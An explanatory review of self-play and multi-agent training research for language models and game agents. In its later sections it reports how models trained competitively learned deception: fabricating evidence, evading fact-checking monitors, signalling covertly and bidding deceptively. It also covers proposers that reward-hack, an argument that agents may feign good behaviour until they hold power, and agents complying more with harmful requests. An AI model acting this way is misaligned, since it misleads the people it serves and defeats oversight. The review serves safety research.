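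XLand is good evidence that a changing series of problems can build general skills, but weaker evidence that those problems must come from rival agents. Its agents trained alongside opponents saved from earlier generations, which did not adapt during a match-up. A separate program chose the tasks, accepting those on which the agent seldom scored highly but reliably did better than random actions, and on which random actions did badly. Removing this filter while keeping the rest of the method the same reduced performance on the agent's weaker tasks by roughly 65%.

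### Newer experiments

Later researchers have tried to select opponents and worlds together. Choosing the hardest arena and the hardest opponent separately could miss the hardest pair, because an arena that is hard against one opponent may be easy against another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that looks for the pairs of world and opponent in which the learner falls furthest short of the score it could have achieved. Over training, its laser-tag arenas filled with walls and its racing tracks developed sharp turns.

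Samvelyan also searched for weaknesses in a leading agent for video-game football, dividing the pitch into 160 cells, placing the ball in each and altering the situation to make the agent do as badly as possible. One weakness involved the offside rule. An agent that wins consistently can therefore have weaknesses that its usual opponents never exploit but a new opponent might.

A second line of work trains agents with less guidance and no opponent. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), researchers gave cooperating agents a single goal state to reach. The agents explored in a coordinated way that nobody had specified, and they outperformed a method that sets intermediate goals. But single agents trained in a related way also explore effectively, so the unexpected behaviour may come more from how the agents represent their world than from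 training together.

In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), a language model wrote programs to control a pursuer and an evader in a game of tag between cars, then revised them based on how they performed against each other. It tried many approaches, including search and reinforcement learning, and its best programs beat strong human-designed ones. The model's weights stayed fixed, as in the Core War experiments of Kumar and colleagues, so only the programs improved.

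Agents trained together in a rich simulated world do not necessarily discover much in it. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) introduced a large survival world for groups of agents, and agents trained there with existing methods struggled to explore and cooperate.

### Which surprises matter for safety

New strategies in closed games are the least worrying kind of unforeseen behaviour. A chess opening cannot cause harm outside the game, and the designers of AlphaZero wanted it to find good ones. Such strategies matter mainly because they show how hard it is to predict what a system will learn. In a less closed setting, a strategy can obey every rule and still do harm. For example, a trading agent might find a legal way to profit by making a market less stable.

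Exploited flaws are a greater concern during training. Agents respond to the environment as it is, so any difference between it and what its designers believe it to be may become a source of reward. In hide-and-seek, one such difference let seekers ride on boxes, and the designers could change the simulator or leave the trick in as a curiosity. If the training environment were a network of real computers, the difference might be a security hole that let an agent reach other people's systems, and fixing the hole later would not undo what the agent had done there.

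However, a particular exploit is usually of little use elsewhere. Box surfing depends on one simulator's movement controls, and a seeker that learns it does not learn to look for flaws in general. In these experiments, the training process did most of the searching for flaws, over hundreds of millions of games. The danger would be greater if agents themselves learned to search, as XLand's agent may have begun to do when it threw objects around until something worked.

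That is why general skills matter most after training ends. Designers can repair a flawed simulator and limit a chess program to chess, but they can't confine a general skill to the tasks they had in mind. The evidence from games is also weakest for general skills. XLand offers a few suggestive episodes, and OpenAI's attempts to reuse hide-and-seek skills on other tasks had mixed results.

### What a small set of actions cannot show

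Behaviour can be hard to foresee even when an agent has only a few actions to choose from. With ten choices at each of 100 steps, an agent has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions, which is more than the number of different 50-character lines a person could type on a standard English keyboard. An agent typing commands into a computer differs from a hide-and-seek agent in how far the effects of its actions can reach, because it might delete files or send messages, while the hide-and-seek agent can only rearrange boxes.

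The absence of a dangerous behaviour in these worlds is weak evidence of safety, because the agents may have had no way to produce it. Hide-and-seek agents never lied to their designers, copied themselves or tampered with their reward, but they had no means of doing so. What they did discover is more informative, because they had only three types of action and still found a trick that the designers had overlooked.

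The agents in these games also started with very little knowledge. Nearly all of them began by acting at random, and some needed millions of games to learn what a child could grasp from one demonstration. The hide-and-seek agents had no prior knowledge of ramps, and the wrestling agents had none of feints. A language model starts this kind of training with much human knowledge, including descriptions of tricks and software flaws. It might reach an unexpected strategy much sooner, and it would then be harder to tell whether the training had created the skill or brought out one the model already had.

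## Does self-play give language models abilities they lacked?

Self-play has mostly made language models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. In a few results from 2026, models learned to solve problems that were out of practical reach before training. The two outcomes are hard to tell apart because much of what a model has already learned from human writing doesn't show in its first answer to a question.

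### How Absolute Zero works

Much of the later research builds on *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained one language model as both proposer and solver, without any human-written problems. Every problem involves a Python program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input is 3 and the output is 7. In the first type of problem, the solver gets the program and the 3 and has to predict the 7. In the second, it gets the program and the 7 and has to find an input that produces it. In the third, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and has to write the program.

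Training repeats four steps:

1. The proposer reads a few earlier problems and writes a new one that should differ from them. The very first example is a trivial program that returns its input unchanged.
2. Python runs the new program. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and Python checks the answers.
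4. Both roles earn rewards, and training adjusts the single network that plays them.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

If the solver succeeds in two of eight tries, s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward is only 0.125 for a problem that the solver gets right seven times out of eight, and zero for one that it always or never solves. It is highest, at 0.875, for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight tries. This gives the proposer an incentive to make problems as hard as it can without making them impossible, although Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty.

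### Better mathematics from practising on code

The training problems were all about code, but the models improved most in mathematics. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming. B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model size | Before self-play | After self-play | Gain in points |
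|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 18.8 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
| 7B | 23.9 | 39.1 | 15.2 |
| 14B | 20.2 | 43.0 | 22.8 |

With coding benchmarks included, the gains were 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.9 points in mathematics, whereas models that other teams had trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65.

These figures don't show that the mathematical ability was new. Self-play raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.5 to 38.4, but the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model already scored 37.0. Much of the gain may be ability that other kinds of training also bring out. The gain also depended on the starting model, since Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 3.4 to 6.8.

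The models also picked up habits that training did not explicitly reward. For example, they often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in their programs. The Llama model occasionally produced a worrying chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), which Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment".

### What the base model can do with more attempts

The main sceptical test gives the base model (the model before self-play) more than one attempt at each problem. It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while the trained model always solves six of them and never solves the other four. On pass@1, the trained model scores 60% and the base model averages 5%. With 64 attempts, the base model has a 96% chance of solving each problem, while the trained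 model still solves only six. In this example, training made the model reliable on six problems but unable to solve the other four, and it didn't enable the model to solve any problem that the base model couldn't.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on 3B and 7B models trained with Absolute Zero. The trained models did better than the base models with few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up. The small lead the base models then held was not statistically significant.

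Ordinary reinforcement learning, on problems that people supply, shows a similar pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), this training raised a 14B model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It also found that short training mostly improved the format of answers, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

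According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. The question is hard to settle partly because of how ability is measured. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass@k as a useful but imperfect indicator of what a base model can reach. A model may get the right answer through bad reasoning, and a model that fails 64 times might succeed on the 65th attempt.

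Even if the sceptics are right about single problems, greater reliability can give a model a new ability on longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a base model that gets each step right half the time completes it about once in a million attempts. For practical purposes it can't do the task, even though it can do every step. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the task 12% of the time.

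### The zero-probability argument

Chae and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that self-play can't go beyond the base model. Training of this kind samples answers from the model, then makes the better ones more likely. In simplified form, each update multiplies an answer's probability by a weight and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = old probability × weight ÷ total

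If an answer's old probability is zero, its new probability is also zero, whatever the weight, and it stays zero after every later update. The model will therefore never solve a problem whose correct answers all have zero probability under the base model. This is true even if the model invents its own problems, because the rule applies to each problem separately.

The logic is sound, but the starting assumption almost never holds. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and its standard formula gives every possible next piece a probability above zero. Every finite answer therefore also has a probability above zero, though it may be extremely small. Rounding inside the computer or a setting that cuts off unlikely words can produce true zeros, but these result from how people run the model, not from what it has learned.

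Chae and colleagues anticipate this objection with a second version of the argument, which covers all answers whose probability under the base model is below some tiny threshold. A standard safeguard in training limits how much one update can change the model, so the combined probability of these answers can grow by at most a constant factor per update. They conclude that it stays negligible, but this bound alone doesn't guarantee that, because the growth compounds. If the factor were 1.2, the limit after 100 updates would be about 80 million times the starting probability.

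AlphaGo Zero shows why the argument proves less than it seems to. Its first random moves gave every legal game of Go some probability, so in this technical sense its training never left the range of its starting policy. But the program could not play better than the world champion when it was moving at random, and it gained that ability through training.

A more practical obstacle is that training can reinforce only the answers it samples. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it has about an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 1,600 attempts. At 1 in a billion, the chance is less than 1 in 500,000. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about standard training, in which a problem with no correct attempts gives the model nothing to learn from.

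Self-play may offer a way around this obstacle. The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on an easy problem can raise the probability of a correct answer to a harder one that it has never solved. If that probability rises from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000, ordinary sampling can find a correct answer. Experiments are needed to show whether a proposer can supply the right easier problems.

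In one experiment, self-play mostly failed to give a model abilities it lacked. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, trained an 8B model separately for each of a set of difficult programming problems. The proposer read the target problem and wrote simpler, related ones. For a target about the greatest common divisors of groups of numbers, one practice problem asked for the largest number that divides at least K elements of a list. The solver trained on the practice problems and received no feedback on the target itself.

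Across the whole set, the share of correct answers to the targets rose by 35 percentage points. But on problems that the base model had solved in at most 10% of 512 attempts, the gain was close to zero. This limit is much tighter than the mathematical one, because the base model had solved all of these problems at least once. The setting was also demanding, since the model had one target at a time and could not check its answers to that target.

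### Loops that stall

Other methods get the reward from a different source, and most of them plateau. R-Zero, also from 2025, does not use Python to check answers. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how R-Zero trains a proposer and a solver in turn, both starting from the same base model. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the attempts give that answer. Before a penalty for repetition, the reward is 0.5 if five of ten attempts agree and 0.1 if nine agree. A weakness of this method is that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

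*SPIRAL* (2025) is closer to the self-play of Go and chess. A language model plays zero-sum games in text over several turns, and the result of the game supplies the reward. Li and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, using average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.6 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 |
| SPIRAL | 47.0 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 |
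| R-Diverse | 52.6 |

SPIRAL's gain of 4.4 points is notable because the model was trained on games rather than mathematics. But the transfer was uneven, and the model's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 41.0 to 38.4.

R-Zero typically stopped improving after three rounds of training, and its scores then drifted back towards those of the base model. Li and colleagues traced this to repeated questions that R-Zero's repetition penalty missed. The measured penalty fell during training even though repetition was increasing. The penalty compares only the wording of questions within the current batch, so a proposer can reuse old questions in a later round, or turn a problem about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that requires the same calculation.

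R-Diverse compares each new question with those from all earlier rounds and judges similarity by the steps needed to solve them. With these changes, the model kept improving through all five rounds the researchers ran. The remedy resembles training against past opponents in games.

### Proposers that hack their reward

A proposer can also learn to write problems that are difficult but useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (April 2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues argue that this kind of reward hacking explains why earlier methods stalled. They ran self-play for much longer than previous studies, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. In each round, the solver made eight attempts to prove each of 3,323 target theorems. For each target still unsolved, the proposer wrote a related theorem meant to be easier.

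When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it eventually produced long, convoluted theorems whose conclusions joined many alternatives with "or". More than 80% of its theorems came to have such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver had more practice problems of suitable difficulty, but they did not help it prove more of the targets. Absolute Zero's formula has the same weakness because it rewards difficulty regardless of its source.

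Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, which is a copy of the starting model that does not learn during self-play. It scores each practice theorem on relevance to the target and clarity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the guide's score, so a convoluted theorem with a difficulty reward of 0.75 earns only 0.075 if the guide gives it 0.1. With this change, the practice theorems kept roughly the same length and form as the targets throughout the run.

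After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B model had solved more of the targets than a 671B model from the same family that had four attempts at each, or about 13,000 in total. The comparison favors the small model, which had trained on these theorems for about 200 rounds and was credited with every target it had proved at any point. The result shows that long practice on a fixed set of problems can make up for a model being almost 100 times smaller, but not that the small model became better at mathematics in general than the large one.

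The comparisons that start from the same 7B model are more informative. Self-play with a guide solved more targets than either repeated sampling from the unchanged model or the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning, which left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of these within 8 million attempts, with steady progress from the start. Some of these successes may be due to the longer run, or to luck, in that a second run of ordinary training would have solved the same theorems. Still, this is good evidence that self-play can solve problems that sampling and ordinary training do not solve with roughly similar effort.

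The guide accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimate that the model would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more, since a version with neither the targets nor the guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

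People were also more involved than "self-guided" implies. They chose the targets, and they wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they checked the proposer's theorems for flaws.

Two other variations show how each role depends on the other. When the proposer did not learn, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could offer and ran out of useful practice. When a different training method made the solver's answers too uniform, the solver either always or never solved a given problem, so the proposer received no reward and had no signal to learn from.

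### Larger models and richer tasks

By late 2026, self-play had moved beyond short problems with one right answer. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models of up to 30 billion parameters that write complete training environments, such as games or sets of simulated software tools, as programs with their own rules and scoring. The proposer, which writes the environment, also writes a hint for the solver attempting it. Part of the proposer's reward depends on how much the hint improves the solver's score. In one environment, the solver's average score rose from 0 without the hint to 1 with it, which suggests the task was just beyond what it could do alone.

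Training on games raised average scores on eight benchmarks by 5.2 points for the 4B model, 5.7 for the 8B model and 8.1 for the 30B model. A fixed set of environments that each model generated before training added only about 1 point at every size, while a fixed set designed by people added 2.8 to 3.9 points. Most of the 30B model's gain came on puzzles that require the same broad skills as the training games. Its scores on two competition-mathematics tests rose by only about 1 point.

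The 30B model also changed how it approached problems. Early in training, it tried to work out a complete answer before acting and could not recover if the environment rejected it. Later, it ran small tests first and drew its conclusion from the results. The solver's reward was for completing tasks and did not specify this approach. This general skill appeared under self-play, although a model trained on human writing would already have been exposed to the practice of testing ideas against evidence.

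The system depended heavily on outside material. The proposer read passages from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Without them, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues say that even with the documents, the base model's abilities limit how complex the environments can become.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to tasks with no single correct answer, such as research reports and creative writing. A proposer writes tasks based on a source document, and a solver has to find the information for itself. A fixed copy of the starting model acts as the judge, writing a marking scheme from the document and grading the solver's answers. Over three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average on eight benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8. Both the proposer and the solver needed safeguards against reward hacking. Without them, the proposer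 wrote generic tasks unrelated to its document, and the solver's answers kept getting longer because the judge tended to score longer answers higher.

Developers can also aim the proposer at skills they want. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver in the same direction as a small set of reference tasks. With coding tasks as the reference, a 7B model scored 1.5 points higher in coding and 2.7 points higher in mathematics than with Absolute Zero's reward. The larger gain was in mathematics, which was outside the reference set, so steering the proposer does not limit the solver to learning the targeted skills.

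### What small models can show about frontier systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, trained on academic budgets. Some of the lessons should carry over to the most capable systems. For example, a reward based only on success rates encourages pointlessly difficult problems at any model size. It is less clear how severe this would be in larger models, because a larger guide may be better at recognising useless problems, but a larger proposer may also be better at making them look useful.

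The sizes of the gains in these studies do not support a confident estimate of how much a frontier model would improve. In Absolute Zero, larger models improved more, but the trend rests on three models from one family, and the 14B model had more room to improve because it began with a lower mathematics score than the 7B model. SPADE's gains also grew with model size, but its 8B model reasoned at length before answering and the other two did not. In SCOPE, which compared models of similar size, the weakest model improved most and the strongest improved least.

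The limit set by the base model is also less reassuring for stronger models. If self-play mainly makes occasional successes reliable, its results depend on what the model can already do some of the time. An 8B model may occasionally solve a medium-difficulty programming problem, while a frontier model could occasionally find serious flaws in widely used software. Making that second skill reliable would matter even if it didn't count as a new ability.

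Positive results from small models are more informative than negative ones. Bailey and colleagues showed that self-play can solve problems that ordinary training missed, and this is probably true of larger models too. A 7B model, on the other hand, may plateau because of a weak proposer, a short training run or a poor reward, all of which a well-funded developer could improve. A direct test would give a frontier model the same large number of attempts at the same problems before and after self-play. For closed models, only the developers have the checkpoints needed to run this test.

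## Would competition also select for deception and other dangerous traits?

Competition can select for deception when misleading others earns reward and nobody can easily check what an agent says. Experiments with small language models show this, although the effects are often modest. The same training can also teach agents to share information with teammates. The case that competition would produce other dangerous traits, such as a lasting desire for power, is still mostly theoretical.

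### Ngo's argument from human evolution

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the case for concern in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) and restated it in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021). It has four premises:

1. Rivalry between humans helped to produce human intelligence, and plausibly also deception, manipulation and the pursuit of power.
2. Developers might build highly capable AI in a similar way, by letting many agents compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world.
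3. These agents could acquire the same traits, because much of what they learned would come from dealing with each other and not directly from the reward.
4. A short round of later training on real tasks might not remove the traits.

To show how traits could arise without a specific reward, Ngo imagines agents that are rewarded for gathering virtual food. To gather more than their rivals, they might invent ways of communicating or form coalitions. The developers would have no use for the food, only for the general skills that agents learn while competing for it. In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, the explicit incentive would leave the agents' own incentives largely undetermined. Bad behaviour would also be hard to penalise, because nobody has a clear idea of what good behaviour is when the tasks have no value of their own.

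The premise about later training is about fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a model to a particular job. Suppose gathering resources helped an agent in almost every situation, so it came to want resources for their own sake. Developers then fine-tune it to run a company. The agent could lose its desire for resources, or it could work out that the best way to get them is to behave well until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks pretending is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, whereas losing the desire means undoing something that training had reinforced for a very long time.

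In the 2021 post, Ngo warns that he does not believe all eight of its claims as stated, and he calls the link between competition and dangerous human traits only plausible.

The fine-tuning premise matters because developers could tolerate bad habits during self-play if later training reliably removed them. Ngo's reasoning assumes that an agent has a stable goal and knows enough about its situation to hide it. An agent with only a collection of habits might learn new ones. As a remedy, Ngo suggested rewarding obedience to humans during the long first phase, while an agent's motives are still forming. Researchers who have trained language models in hidden-role games and simulated markets have not tested whether fine-tuning would undo what the models learned.

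### Group life also produced honesty

In the comments on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, one reader objected that honesty evolved in humans through the same process as deception. A second reader replied that honesty evolved only because groups had ways to penalize lying or to let individuals make commitments. Without such pressure, the second reader expected deception to win out.

The second reader quoted an example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in which altruism spreads only when those who benefit are closely enough related to those who take the risk. A rare gene makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of dying. If the child is the carrier's own, or a brother or sister, there is an even chance that it has the gene too. Ten rescues then save five copies of the gene on average and lose one. For a nephew or grandchild the ratio is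 only 2.5 to 1, and for a first cousin the advantage is very slight.

In AI training, the reward determines whether agents benefit from helping each other, as kinship does in Haldane's example, and designers choose the reward. If teammates share a reward, an agent that misleads a teammate into a mistake lowers its own reward too. In a zero-sum game, an agent gains from every mistake its opponent makes, even when the opponent is a copy of itself, as in Go self-play.

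Whether competition selects for deception should also depend on whether lies are discovered. An agent caught lying can lose the trust of partners it deals with repeatedly, but this doesn't matter if it meets each partner only once. Even if agents learn to be honest with each other, they might not be honest with people, just as humans who are loyal to their own group sometimes deceive outsiders.

### Training on games with hidden roles

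Social deduction games test these conditions well because they contain both teammates and enemies. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are, while the villagers know only their own roles. The villagers win by voting out the werewolves, who win by staying hidden. The rules reward the hidden side for deception, so it's no surprise when that side learns to deceive. Experiments with these games are more informative when they show what the other side learns, what form the deception takes and whether it carries over to other settings.

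Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained both sides in repeated rounds against earlier versions of each other. They used a simplified version of the video game Among Us, in which four crewmates carry out tasks and one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. Between messages, the researchers asked each crewmate whom it suspected. With B as the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates gave to the real imposter, a crewmate's message earned:

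reward = B after the message − B before the message

If three crewmates assigned the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 after it, the sum B rose from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker received a reward of 0.6. The imposter's reward had the opposite sign, so it gained by making the crewmates less confident that it was the imposter.

The imposters learned to accuse others in return and to imitate the way crewmates talked, although untrained imposters did some of this too. More surprisingly, the crewmates often made up evidence to convince the others to eject the right player. They had no conflict of interest with their listeners, but their reward depended on what those listeners believed, not on whether the message was true. A shared goal is therefore not enough to produce honesty. Sarkar and colleagues warn that such behaviour could be dangerous outside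 the game.

The made-up evidence appeared in the first round of training, before the imposter had begun to learn, so it did not require an adapting rival. Another surprise did depend on several agents learning at once. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking in discussions and voted out the only player who still talked, the imposter. Silence worked for each crewmate only because the others had also learned it. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. Such a convention involves no lie, but it shows that agents trained together can develop signals that an outsider would struggle to read, so hidden messages between them are also a concern.

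*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how deception changed during training. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning turns by stronger models in three hidden-role games. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the model won or lost and a penalty for badly formatted moves. Qwen3-4B played one seat, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model that was not being trained, played the opposing team.

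The researchers also tested the model outside the games, in 290 conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one about a product with a faulty zipper, the untrained model said there were no known issues, while the model trained to imitate winning turns mentioned the fault.

| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
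| In games: hidden player accuses someone it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| In games: hidden player states a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| In conversations: outright falsehood | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| In conversations: partial lie, such as concealing or evading | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| In conversations: truthful | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |

The game figures are shares of the hidden side's speeches. Reinforcement learning moved the model away from outright falsehoods and towards framing and evasion, without making it significantly more or less truthful overall. He and colleagues attribute the change in the games to what other players could check. Players can use the public record to refute a false statement about a past vote, but not a claim that somebody seems suspicious. The game Undercover, which the falsehood figures leave out, is an exception. Its hidden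 players, whose secret word differs from the majority's, came to copy the majority's description in half of their speeches.

Anyone who monitored the model by checking facts would have found it more honest after every stage of training, both in the games and outside them. A monitor would also have to notice what the model left out and whom it blamed.

The majority side learned better habits. In Werewolf, one villager, the Seer, privately learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. The share of the Seer's speeches that disclosed such a result rose from 35% to 63%. Across six games, the majority side's win rate against a model not used in training rose from 40.8% to 57.2%. The hidden side's win rate against that model stayed at 37.5%, although it rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma. Cooperation therefore transferred to a new opponent better than deception did. Training against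 only one opponent may explain this difference, and training against more varied opponents could teach deception that works more widely.

He and colleagues' detailed results on deception come from the version with a fixed opponent, so none of this came from mutual adaptation. They also tried self-play, with one model playing both teams, but the run collapsed after about 90 updates when the model began producing endless text.

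Deception may also be harder to learn from wins and losses alone than these results suggest. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player at a time in six such games, rewarding only wins. Progress was erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended near 0.38. A win depends on so many players' choices that it gives little information about whether any single message helped. The method of He and colleagues may have worked better because their model had first imitated winning play.

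Rewarding influence directly was more effective. Zhang and colleagues trained a player called the Minion, who is on the werewolf's side, to draw the other players' votes to an innocent player of its choice. After training, the votes landed on that player more often in all five models, by between 2.1% and 28.7%. With the most improved model, the werewolf team's win rate rose by 48%. The researchers call social influence a dual-use capability, since the same skill could help a team agree on a good plan. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so training a model to manipulate a vote does not require a frontier developer's resources.

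In another game, Avalon, a player called the Assassin can win at the end by identifying one particular opponent. Trained only on wins and losses, the Assassin learned to give short, agreeable replies during the game and save its effort for the final guess. A simpler explanation for this apparent scheming is that most of what the Assassin said had little effect on whether it won, so training gave it no reason to say more.

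### Training to win over an audience

Companies have more reason to train models to sell products than to play Werewolf. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested such training on two 8B models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

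Another model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new items for harmful content. The table shows how often it found any before and after training with the second method.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
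| Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Some of the changes were subtle. One trained model described a case for a sports watch as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

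The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The researchers tested 1,024 articles, so the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's disinformation rate fell. Qwen misrepresented the product in only about four more pitches, which could easily be chance.

The paper's summary also oversimplifies the trade-off by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two numbers come from different training methods. Under the method that gave Llama the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Qwen, trained with the same method, misrepresented products more often, but its sales barely changed.

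El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The traits that training selects for therefore depend on what the audience likes. The gains in persuasion also extended to real people. Human participants favoured the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's in 56.2% of choices.

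It is less clear that competition caused the harm. No rival learned during this training, and the two versions that competed came from the same model. A monopolist that trained a model to please customers might see the same result. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding persuasion can increase deception. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to compare this training with training in which sellers adapt to each other.

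Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), list selection pressures among seven risk factors for multi-agent systems. Like Ngo, they consider it plausible that competition favoured traits such as aggression and dishonesty in humans and could do the same in AI. They add that the danger is greater when developers select agents for outperforming others, because one agent then gains from another's loss. Their concern also covers selection by the people who deploy and use AI. If customers keep choosing the more persuasive of two sales agents, the market favours persuasion even when neither developer trained for it.

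### The "uh-oh moment"

The worrying chain of thought in Absolute Zero came from self-play, but it is a single published example. While inventing a programming problem, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Read literally, this sounds like the hostility towards people that Ngo's argument would lead us to fear.

There are more ordinary explanations. The proposer's job was to write problems that the solver would find difficult, so outsmarting a machine was close to its task. Human writing also contains many boasts about outwitting people, and a language model can reproduce one without acting on it. This model went on to write a programming exercise.

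To show that self-play had produced a dangerous trait, researchers would need to count hostile statements before and after training and check whether the model's behaviour changed as well. One striking passage isn't enough to show this, but it is a reason to read more of the chains of thought from these runs, particularly since nothing in the reward would have discouraged a hostile remark.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

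Some agents improve by rewriting their instructions or keeping notes on past tasks, without further training of the underlying model. Their behavior therefore shows more about how a model acts when it has an incentive to deceive than about which traits selection would give it.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models compete for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, and a client chose between bids without seeing the profiles. After a session, a bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its strategy. In the version where the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%.

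The researchers conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means that rare alternatives cannot displace it. Testing this would take many generations, but their agents revised their strategies only once. GPT-5 had also deceived the client in 94% of sessions before that revision, so the revision did not introduce deception.

Ying and colleagues told some agents to develop honest strategies, and one of them, Gemini, won every contract. This doesn't show that honesty can win, because Gemini still made deceptive claims in roughly 40% of its turns, and made more of them per session than agents with no guidance. The setting also favoured lying, because the client couldn't check claims and the bidders had no reputation to protect.

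Agents can become less safe even without rivals. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Absolute Zero, let agents built on seven models take notes while doing harmless tasks online or in a simulated home. They then gave the agents harmful requests. On one web test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the requests without the notes and 50% with them. The rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 17% to 23%. All seven models became less safe on all three tests.

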